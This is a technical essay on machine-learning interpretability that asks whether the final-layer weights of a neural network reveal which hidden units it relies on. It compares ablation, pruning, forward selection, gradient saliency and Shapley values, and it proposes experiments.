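The 2020 network is well suited to testing this. An experimenter can add a small bright patch to each Fashion-MNIST picture, in one of ten positions, so that the position matches the class in 95% of the training pictures. After training, they rank the groups by weight as before and score the groups' probes on two versions of the test set, one with the same correlation and one with the patch in a random position. If groups with large weights do better than groups with small weights on the first version but not on the second, SGD has given more weight to groups that fit, but not to groups that generalise to changed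 conditions.

A probe trained on the patched pictures may rely on the patch, so the experimenter should also train probes on pictures with random patches. A group that does badly with the first kind of probe but well with the second contains information about clothing. The experimenter can also retrain the output layer on pictures with random patches and see which groups gain weight. This takes little compute, because the output layer has only 2,010 adjustable numbers.

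### Generalisation without help from SGD

SGD could favour groups of hidden units that fit the data well even if this isn't why networks generalise. A rival explanation is that networks generalise mainly because of how their architecture turns parameters into functions. If most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise, almost any training method that fits the data should find one that generalises.

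The online essay *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* explains work by Mingard that supports this view. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and some functions take up far more of the space of possible weights than others. Mingard's results suggest that simple functions take up the most space. Since simple functions often generalise well, a network with randomly chosen weights that happens to fit the training data would tend to generalise too.

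In a comment on the essay, a reader works out a very small case. A single unit takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum plus a constant is positive. If the two weights and the constant are chosen uniformly between −1 and 1, the unit outputs 1 for every input with probability 13/48, computes "or" with probability 2/48, and computes "and" with probability 1/48. Before any training, the unit is thus 13 times as likely to output 1 for every input as to compute "and".

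Mingard then compared SGD with random sampling, which draws complete sets of weights until one classifies every training picture correctly. Random sampling would take far too long on real tasks, so he approximated it. The comparison suggested that SGD is also more likely to find functions that take up more of the weight space. However, the evidence comes from fairly small tasks, and a commenter on the essay points out that the measure of simplicity behind this evidence captures only some of the ways a function can be simple.

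The same comparison could test the 2020 claim. With two classes and eight training pictures, a random network that guesses each label independently fits them all about once in 256 draws, so an experimenter could collect thousands of small networks that fit without training. If groups with large weights fit the data well on their own as often in these networks as in ones trained with SGD, the link doesn't depend on SGD. This is quite possible, because keeping only the networks that fit could create the link by itself. A group with a large weight strongly influences the network's output, so when that output is correct, the group is more likely to be a good predictor.

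Results from Jiang and colleagues are good evidence against the strongest form of the rival account, that the method of training makes no difference. They compared networks with the same architecture and nearly the same final training loss. In about 87% of pairs that differed only in learning rate, the network with the higher rate had the smaller generalisation gap. If the architecture alone determined how well a network generalises, the learning rate wouldn't matter so consistently.

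Architecture mattered at least as consistently, though. In about 95% of pairs that differed only in depth, the deeper network had the smaller gap. The choice between SGD with momentum and two other popular optimisers had almost no consistent effect. However, all three use random minibatches, so this comparison can't show what would happen without them. Architecture probably explains much of why networks generalise, because it makes good solutions common, while settings such as the learning rate affect which of them training finds.

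None of this shows that the learning rate affects generalisation by changing how hidden units are weighted. An experimenter could test this by training the 2020 network with each combination of three learning rates and three batch sizes, using ten random starts per combination and stopping all 90 runs at the same training loss. For each run, the experimenter would measure the test error and the correlation between weight and standalone fit. If runs with a stronger correlation also have lower test error, even among runs with the same settings, giving more weight to well-fitting groups may help networks generalise. If test error varies with the learning rate while the correlation stays the same, something else explains the learning rate's effect.

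## What final-layer weights say about which units a network relies on

If SGD gave the largest weights to the hidden units that a network relies on most, an analyst could find those units from the final-layer weights, which would help with shrinking the network or explaining its predictions. But reliance concerns what happens when a unit is missing, which analysts usually test by ablation. They remove the unit, or hold its activation constant, and measure how the network's loss or predictions change.

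### Weight, standalone fit and removal loss

The removal loss of a unit is the rise in the network's loss when that unit is ablated. In the linear regression with orthogonal errors, weight, standalone fit and removal loss all give the same ranking. Write $r_i=\|y\|^2/\|e_i\|^2$ for the accuracy of predictor $i$, so that its weight is $r_i/(1+\sum_j r_j)$. Setting that weight to zero and leaving the others alone raises the squared error by

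$$\|y\|^2\,\frac{r_i+r_i^2}{\left(1+\sum_j r_j\right)^2},$$

which is larger for more accurate predictors. In the example where predictor A had four times the weight of predictor B, removing A raises the squared error from 16.7 to 72.2, while removing B raises it only to 22.2.

Hidden units often break these conditions. Suppose a network tells sandals from boots, with equal numbers of each, and a positive score means "sandal". On ordinary pictures, which make up 98% of the data, two duplicate groups of units, G and G′, each output 1 for a sandal and −1 for a boot. Each group has a weight of 3, so sandals score 6 and boots score −6. The other 2% are unusual pictures, half of them sandals. On these, both groups output 0 and the rest of the network contributes −0.5. A single unit, R, is active only on the unusual sandals, where its activation of 1 and weight of 1 raise the score to 0.5.

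The network classifies every picture correctly. Removing either G or G′ halves the scores of ordinary pictures but changes no predictions. Removing both leaves the network guessing on 98% of the pictures. Removing R makes it misclassify every unusual sandal, although R has a third of G's weight and is active on only 1% of the pictures. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its unit's activation makes R look even less important, at 0.1 compared with about 3 for G.

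Even the removal results depend on the measure. Removing G makes the network less confident, which raises its average cross-entropy loss by 0.045, while removing R raises the loss by only 0.005. G therefore matters more to the loss, even though removing R causes more wrong predictions.

A large removal loss doesn't show that a unit carries unique information either. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, distinguish prunable units, which a network can lose with little change to its output, from redundant units, whose activations are linear combinations of others in the same layer. They show that a network can have either kind without the other. To make units that are redundant but not prunable, they copy a unit with weight $\theta$ and give the two copies the weights

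$$\tfrac12(\theta+b)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(\theta-b).$$

If $\theta=1$ and $b=10$, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5. Together they have the same effect as the original weight of 1, but removing the second copy multiplies that effect by 5.5, and removing the first reverses its sign. Both copies have large weights and fit the data equally well, and removing either one alone does great damage, although either could produce the original effect by itself with a weight of 1.

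Refitting the output layer after each removal reveals this kind of redundancy. An ablation with the other weights fixed measures how much the trained network uses a unit, while refitting tests whether the remaining activations contain the same information as the removed unit. Refitting fully compensates for removing either copy, but not for removing R, because nothing else in the network separates the unusual sandals from the unusual boots.

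The constant that replaces a unit's activation also matters. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting units to their average activation damaged performance more than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that many ReLU units are off for most pictures, so zero is a more typical value for them than the average. In the penultimate layer, setting a unit to its average is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the constant term in each class score. It isn't obvious which choice is better there, so reporting both makes sense.

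### Magnitude pruning as model selection

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values, or the units with those weights. Lyle and colleagues relied on their theorem about regression weights when they likened SGD followed by pruning to Bayesian model selection. If the model with the highest $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D})$ gets the largest weight, deleting every other weight leaves that model.

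For Bayesian linear models, the likeness holds if the theorem's conditions on scale and errors are met, if each model predicts each point before learning from it, and if $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D})$ and the marginal likelihood rank the same model first. It fails for duplicates, because their errors are identical. If an analyst uses magnitude pruning to keep two of the sandal network's groups G and G′ and R, it keeps G and G′, which gives 99% accuracy, whereas keeping G and R would give 100%.

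Even when the ranking is correct, the weights are very different from Bayesian probabilities. Suppose two models have total squared errors of 120 and 140, and the noise variance is 1. If their predictions have the right scale, the regression gives the first model only 1.17 times the weight of the second. But their values of $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D})$ differ by 10, so if their log marginal likelihoods differ by the same amount, the first model is about 22,000 times as probable. Keeping only the largest weight therefore resembles Bayesian selection, but keeping the largest half does not resemble a Bayesian average.

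Magnitude pruning can also be used to estimate how many of its weights a trained network uses. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) trained perceptrons of five widths on MNIST with SGD, all to the same loss. The default network had hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, somewhat like the 2020 network. They then repeatedly deleted the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, without retraining, until accuracy had fallen by 5%.

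| Width relative to default | Parameters | Average share still needed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | 16,900 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | 63,700 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,300 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 621,800 |

The widest network could lose a larger share of its weights, but it still needed about 37 times as many as the narrowest. The task doesn't require 600,000 weights, because the narrowest network reached the same loss with far fewer. So the number of weights a network relies on depends on the network as well as the task.

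Schoots and colleagues also checked whether the smallest weights after training were the ones that had started small. They compared the smallest 40% before training with the smallest 40% after it. If the two groups were unrelated, about 16% of all weights would be in both. In the output layer of the default perceptron, 16.7% were. This is mild evidence that final-layer weights don't mostly reflect their starting size, although the overlap was 34.1% in the narrowest perceptron and about 29% in a convolutional network of default width trained with Adam. The comparison covers individual small weights, so it doesn't show what happens to the units with the largest ones.

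Magnitude pruning probably doesn't find the best sub-network of a given size, because some small weights may be crucial and some large ones unimportant.

### Forward selection

Greedy forward selection starts with no units and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the loss most in combination with those already chosen. The first is the unit that gives the lowest loss on its own with its trained weights. Each later choice depends on the remaining error, so a duplicate of a chosen unit usually lowers the loss less than a unit that corrects a new mistake.

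In the sandal network, forward selection by accuracy chooses G, then R, then G′. If it uses cross-entropy loss instead, it chooses G′ second, because the duplicate makes the ordinary predictions more confident.

*Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2020) analyses this method for two-layer networks whose output is the average of their units. In the paper's version, the method can choose a unit more than once, which has the same effect as giving it a larger weight. After $n$ steps, the loss exceeds that of the best weighted average of the units by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. If the original network is large enough to fit the training data even when the labels change slightly, the loss itself falls in proportion to $1/n^2$.

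Backward elimination, which starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes the least useful remaining unit, has no such guarantee. Ye and colleagues give an example with 43 units and two data points whose targets are $(0,1)$. Forward selection fits the targets exactly by choosing a unit with outputs $(-0.5,1)$ four times and a unit with outputs $(2,1)$ once. Backward elimination can only keep or delete each unit, so it can't produce this four-to-one mixture, and its loss never falls below 0.03.

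They also pruned ResNet-34, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, and then trained the pruned networks further.

| Method | Accuracy | Operations per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 73.4% | 3.68 billion |
| Pruning by the size of the weights | 72.1% | 2.79 billion |
| Backward elimination | 73.1% | 2.81 billion |
| Forward selection | 73.5% | 2.64 billion |

Forward selection did best, but the differences are fairly small. The result for pruning by weight also comes from an earlier paper with its own training procedure, and further training lets the remaining units compensate for the deleted ones. The table therefore shows that quite different rankings can lead to similarly accurate networks, but it doesn't show how many units the rankings have in common.

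### Gradient saliency and Shapley values

Gradient-based saliency estimates every unit's removal loss without removing anything. If setting activation $h_j$ to zero were a small change, the loss on one example would change by about

$$\Delta\ell\approx-\,h_j\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j}.$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for all the units. But averaging it over the training examples fails in the penultimate layer of a fully trained network. If training has brought the gradient on every final-layer weight to zero, the product of each unit's activation and each class's residual averages to zero. The estimates for each unit then also average to zero, however important the unit is. Taking the absolute value or square of each example's estimate before averaging avoids this cancellation.

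The estimate can also be much too low when the network is already confident. On an ordinary picture in the sandal network, it predicts that removing G would raise the loss by 0.007, but the actual increase is 0.046. Adding the estimates for G and G′ gives 0.015, but removing both raises the loss by 0.69. The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, and a tiny change to a score of 6 hardly affects the loss.

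Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. To apply them to hidden units, an analyst adds the units to an empty layer in a random order and records how much each one improves accuracy when it arrives. A unit's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big],$$

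where $v(S)$ is the accuracy with only the units in $S$ present and $n$ is the number of units. The values always add up to the difference in accuracy between the full layer and the empty one.

The table applies several of these measures to the sandal network, treating each duplicate group as one unit.

| | Weight | Accuracy of a probe on it alone | Accuracy lost by removing it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
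| G | 3 | 99% | 0 points | 24.5 points |
| G′ | 3 | 99% | 0 points | 24.5 points |
| R | 1 | 51% | 1 point | 1 point |

G improves accuracy by 49 points if it is added before G′ and by nothing if it is added after, so the Shapley value splits the credit equally, giving each duplicate 24.5 points. This division is fair, but an analyst who sees only the 24.5 can't tell whether the group contributes that much on its own or shares a contribution twice as large. Here, comparing the Shapley value with the removal loss shows which is true.

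Exact Shapley values for 200 units would require evaluating $2^{200}$ combinations, so analysts average over a sample of random orderings of the units. This takes little compute in the penultimate layer, because the other units' activations stay the same and only the class scores need recomputing.

### Evidence from ablation

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that respond mainly to one class are more important. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

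$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class it responds to most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that is active on only one class scores 1. In a perceptron trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and removal loss was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

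Selectivity is an incomplete measure of how well a unit fits the data on its own, because a unit can carry some information about several classes. But Morcos and colleagues found much the same when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which measures all the information a unit's activation carries about the class. So the information a unit carries about the labels by itself seems to be a poor guide to how much the network's performance drops when the unit is removed.

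They also compared selectivity directly with the size of convolutional filters' incoming weights. In the CIFAR-10 network, filters with larger weights tended to be less selective, and in an ImageNet network there was no relationship. This is weak evidence against the 2020 claim because these were not final-layer weights. The networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output and so makes the size of its incoming weights largely arbitrary.

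*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit lowers accuracy only slightly on average, but found that it often sharply lowers accuracy on a few classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that gains on other classes can cancel these losses in overall accuracy.

How well a unit's selectivity predicts the damage to single classes when it is ablated is open to interpretation. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* calls selectivity a reasonably good predictor, while *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about −0.22 between selectivity and the largest drop for any class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Selectivity seems to be a weak predictor, since a correlation of that size explains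 about 5% of the variation.

Removing several units at once can also change the result. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes work by Amjad and colleagues, who also found no benefit from selectivity when they removed single units, but found a mild benefit when they removed many together. Redundancy could explain this, because removing only one of two duplicate units reveals little about what they do.

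### How redundancy hides reliance

Morcos and colleagues also removed units in random order and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true labels. Among 192 CIFAR-10 networks with different training settings, the area under the curve of accuracy against units removed had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

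Networks that generalise well therefore tend to depend less on any single unit, so ablating units one at a time is least informative in these networks. They are also the networks where an analyst would most like to know which units are responsible for good performance.

Dropout can also hide a network's reliance on its units, because a network can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several places. In perceptrons that Morcos and colleagues trained with dropout on random labels, accuracy changed little until the share of removed units passed the dropout rate, and then fell quickly. An analyst who removed only a few units would have concluded that the networks didn't rely on those units.

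Width also increases redundancy. Casper and colleagues measured how many units they could remove at random while keeping 80% of a network's predictions the same, and how many were nearly linear combinations of others. In almost every case, doubling a network's width more than doubled both numbers. Changing the variance of the starting weights produced more removable units in some networks and more redundant ones in others. Networks trained on random labels also developed many redundant units, so redundancy alone isn't a sign of good generalisation.

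A trained network may also rely on a property that it didn't need to learn. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty on class selectivity to the training loss and found that networks didn't need selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made performance worse. Ablation after training can't show this, because the network can no longer learn another solution.

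### Deeper layers and transformers

The last hidden layer of a perceptron is the easiest place to compare a unit's weights with how much the network relies on it. Setting a unit in this layer to zero changes each class score by exactly the unit's weight to that class times its activation. In earlier layers, a unit's outgoing weights lead to other hidden units, which may amplify, cancel or block its signal. The size of those weights is therefore a weaker guide to the unit's effect on the predictions.

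Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. The model normalises the final total and multiplies it by the output weights to score each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The closest counterpart to a hidden unit's final-layer weight is the dot product of two vectors: the one the unit adds to the total and the output weights for a given token. This product measures only the unit's direct effect on the token's score, because the unit also affects the later layers, which take the total as input.

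Later layers can also compensate for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair. When researchers remove an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, later heads sometimes perform part of its function. This can't happen when they remove a unit from a perceptron's penultimate layer, because only the output layer comes after it. Duplicates of the unit can limit the damage, but their activations don't change in response.

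Normalisation alone can produce a little self-repair. Suppose one component adds $(3,0)$ to the total, the rest of the model adds $(0,4)$, and the output weights for the correct token are $(1,0.5)$. The total has length 5, so the token's normalised score is $(3+2)/5=1$. Without the component, the length is 4 and the score is $2/4=0.5$. The component directly contributed 0.6, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, because dividing by 4 instead of 5 raises the contribution from the rest of the model from 0.4 to 0.5.

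Redundancy also makes it unclear whether a network has one correct decomposition into components. In the sandal network, G and R together with the rest of the network reproduce every prediction, but so do G′ and R, so an analyst looking for the smallest set of parts that explains the predictions would find two equally good answers. Casper and colleagues' constructions show the same problem on a larger scale, with networks that compute exactly the same function but can have different numbers of prunable and redundant units. Predictions alone therefore can't determine which units a network relies on.

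Parameter decomposition, a more recent approach, splits the network's weights into components instead of treating single units as the parts. The components add up to the original weights and are chosen to be simple and rarely needed together. If two units have identical incoming weights, their rows in the weight matrix form a rank-one matrix, so a method that builds components from such matrices can treat the pair as one component. R would probably be a separate component, needed on only 1% of pictures. But the result depends on how the method balances simplicity against using few components at a time, so different settings may still give different decompositions.

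### What to report besides weights

The protocol for repeating the 2020 experiment already records standalone fit and how often each unit is active. An analyst can add the following at little cost, for single units and for the groups of ten:

- **Removal loss.** Set the activations to zero and then to their average, and report the change in loss, the share of predictions that change and the largest drop in accuracy for any class.
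- **Removal loss after refitting.** Refit the output layer without the unit or group. If the loss recovers, the other units contain the same information.
- **Removal loss where the unit is active.** Measure it separately on those pictures, so that the average doesn't hide a unit like R.
- **Shared work.** Remove highly correlated units together, and give Shapley values for the groups beside their removal losses.

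The analyst should also remove units cumulatively, starting with those that have the smallest weights, and compare the accuracy curve with those for forward selection and at least fifty random orders. If the network loses much less accuracy than it does with random removal, the weights help identify units it can do without. If forward selection keeps accuracy high with far fewer units, the weights don't reveal much of the redundancy among the units. Repeating the comparison on the worst-affected class would show whether small weights belong to units that matter for only a few pictures.
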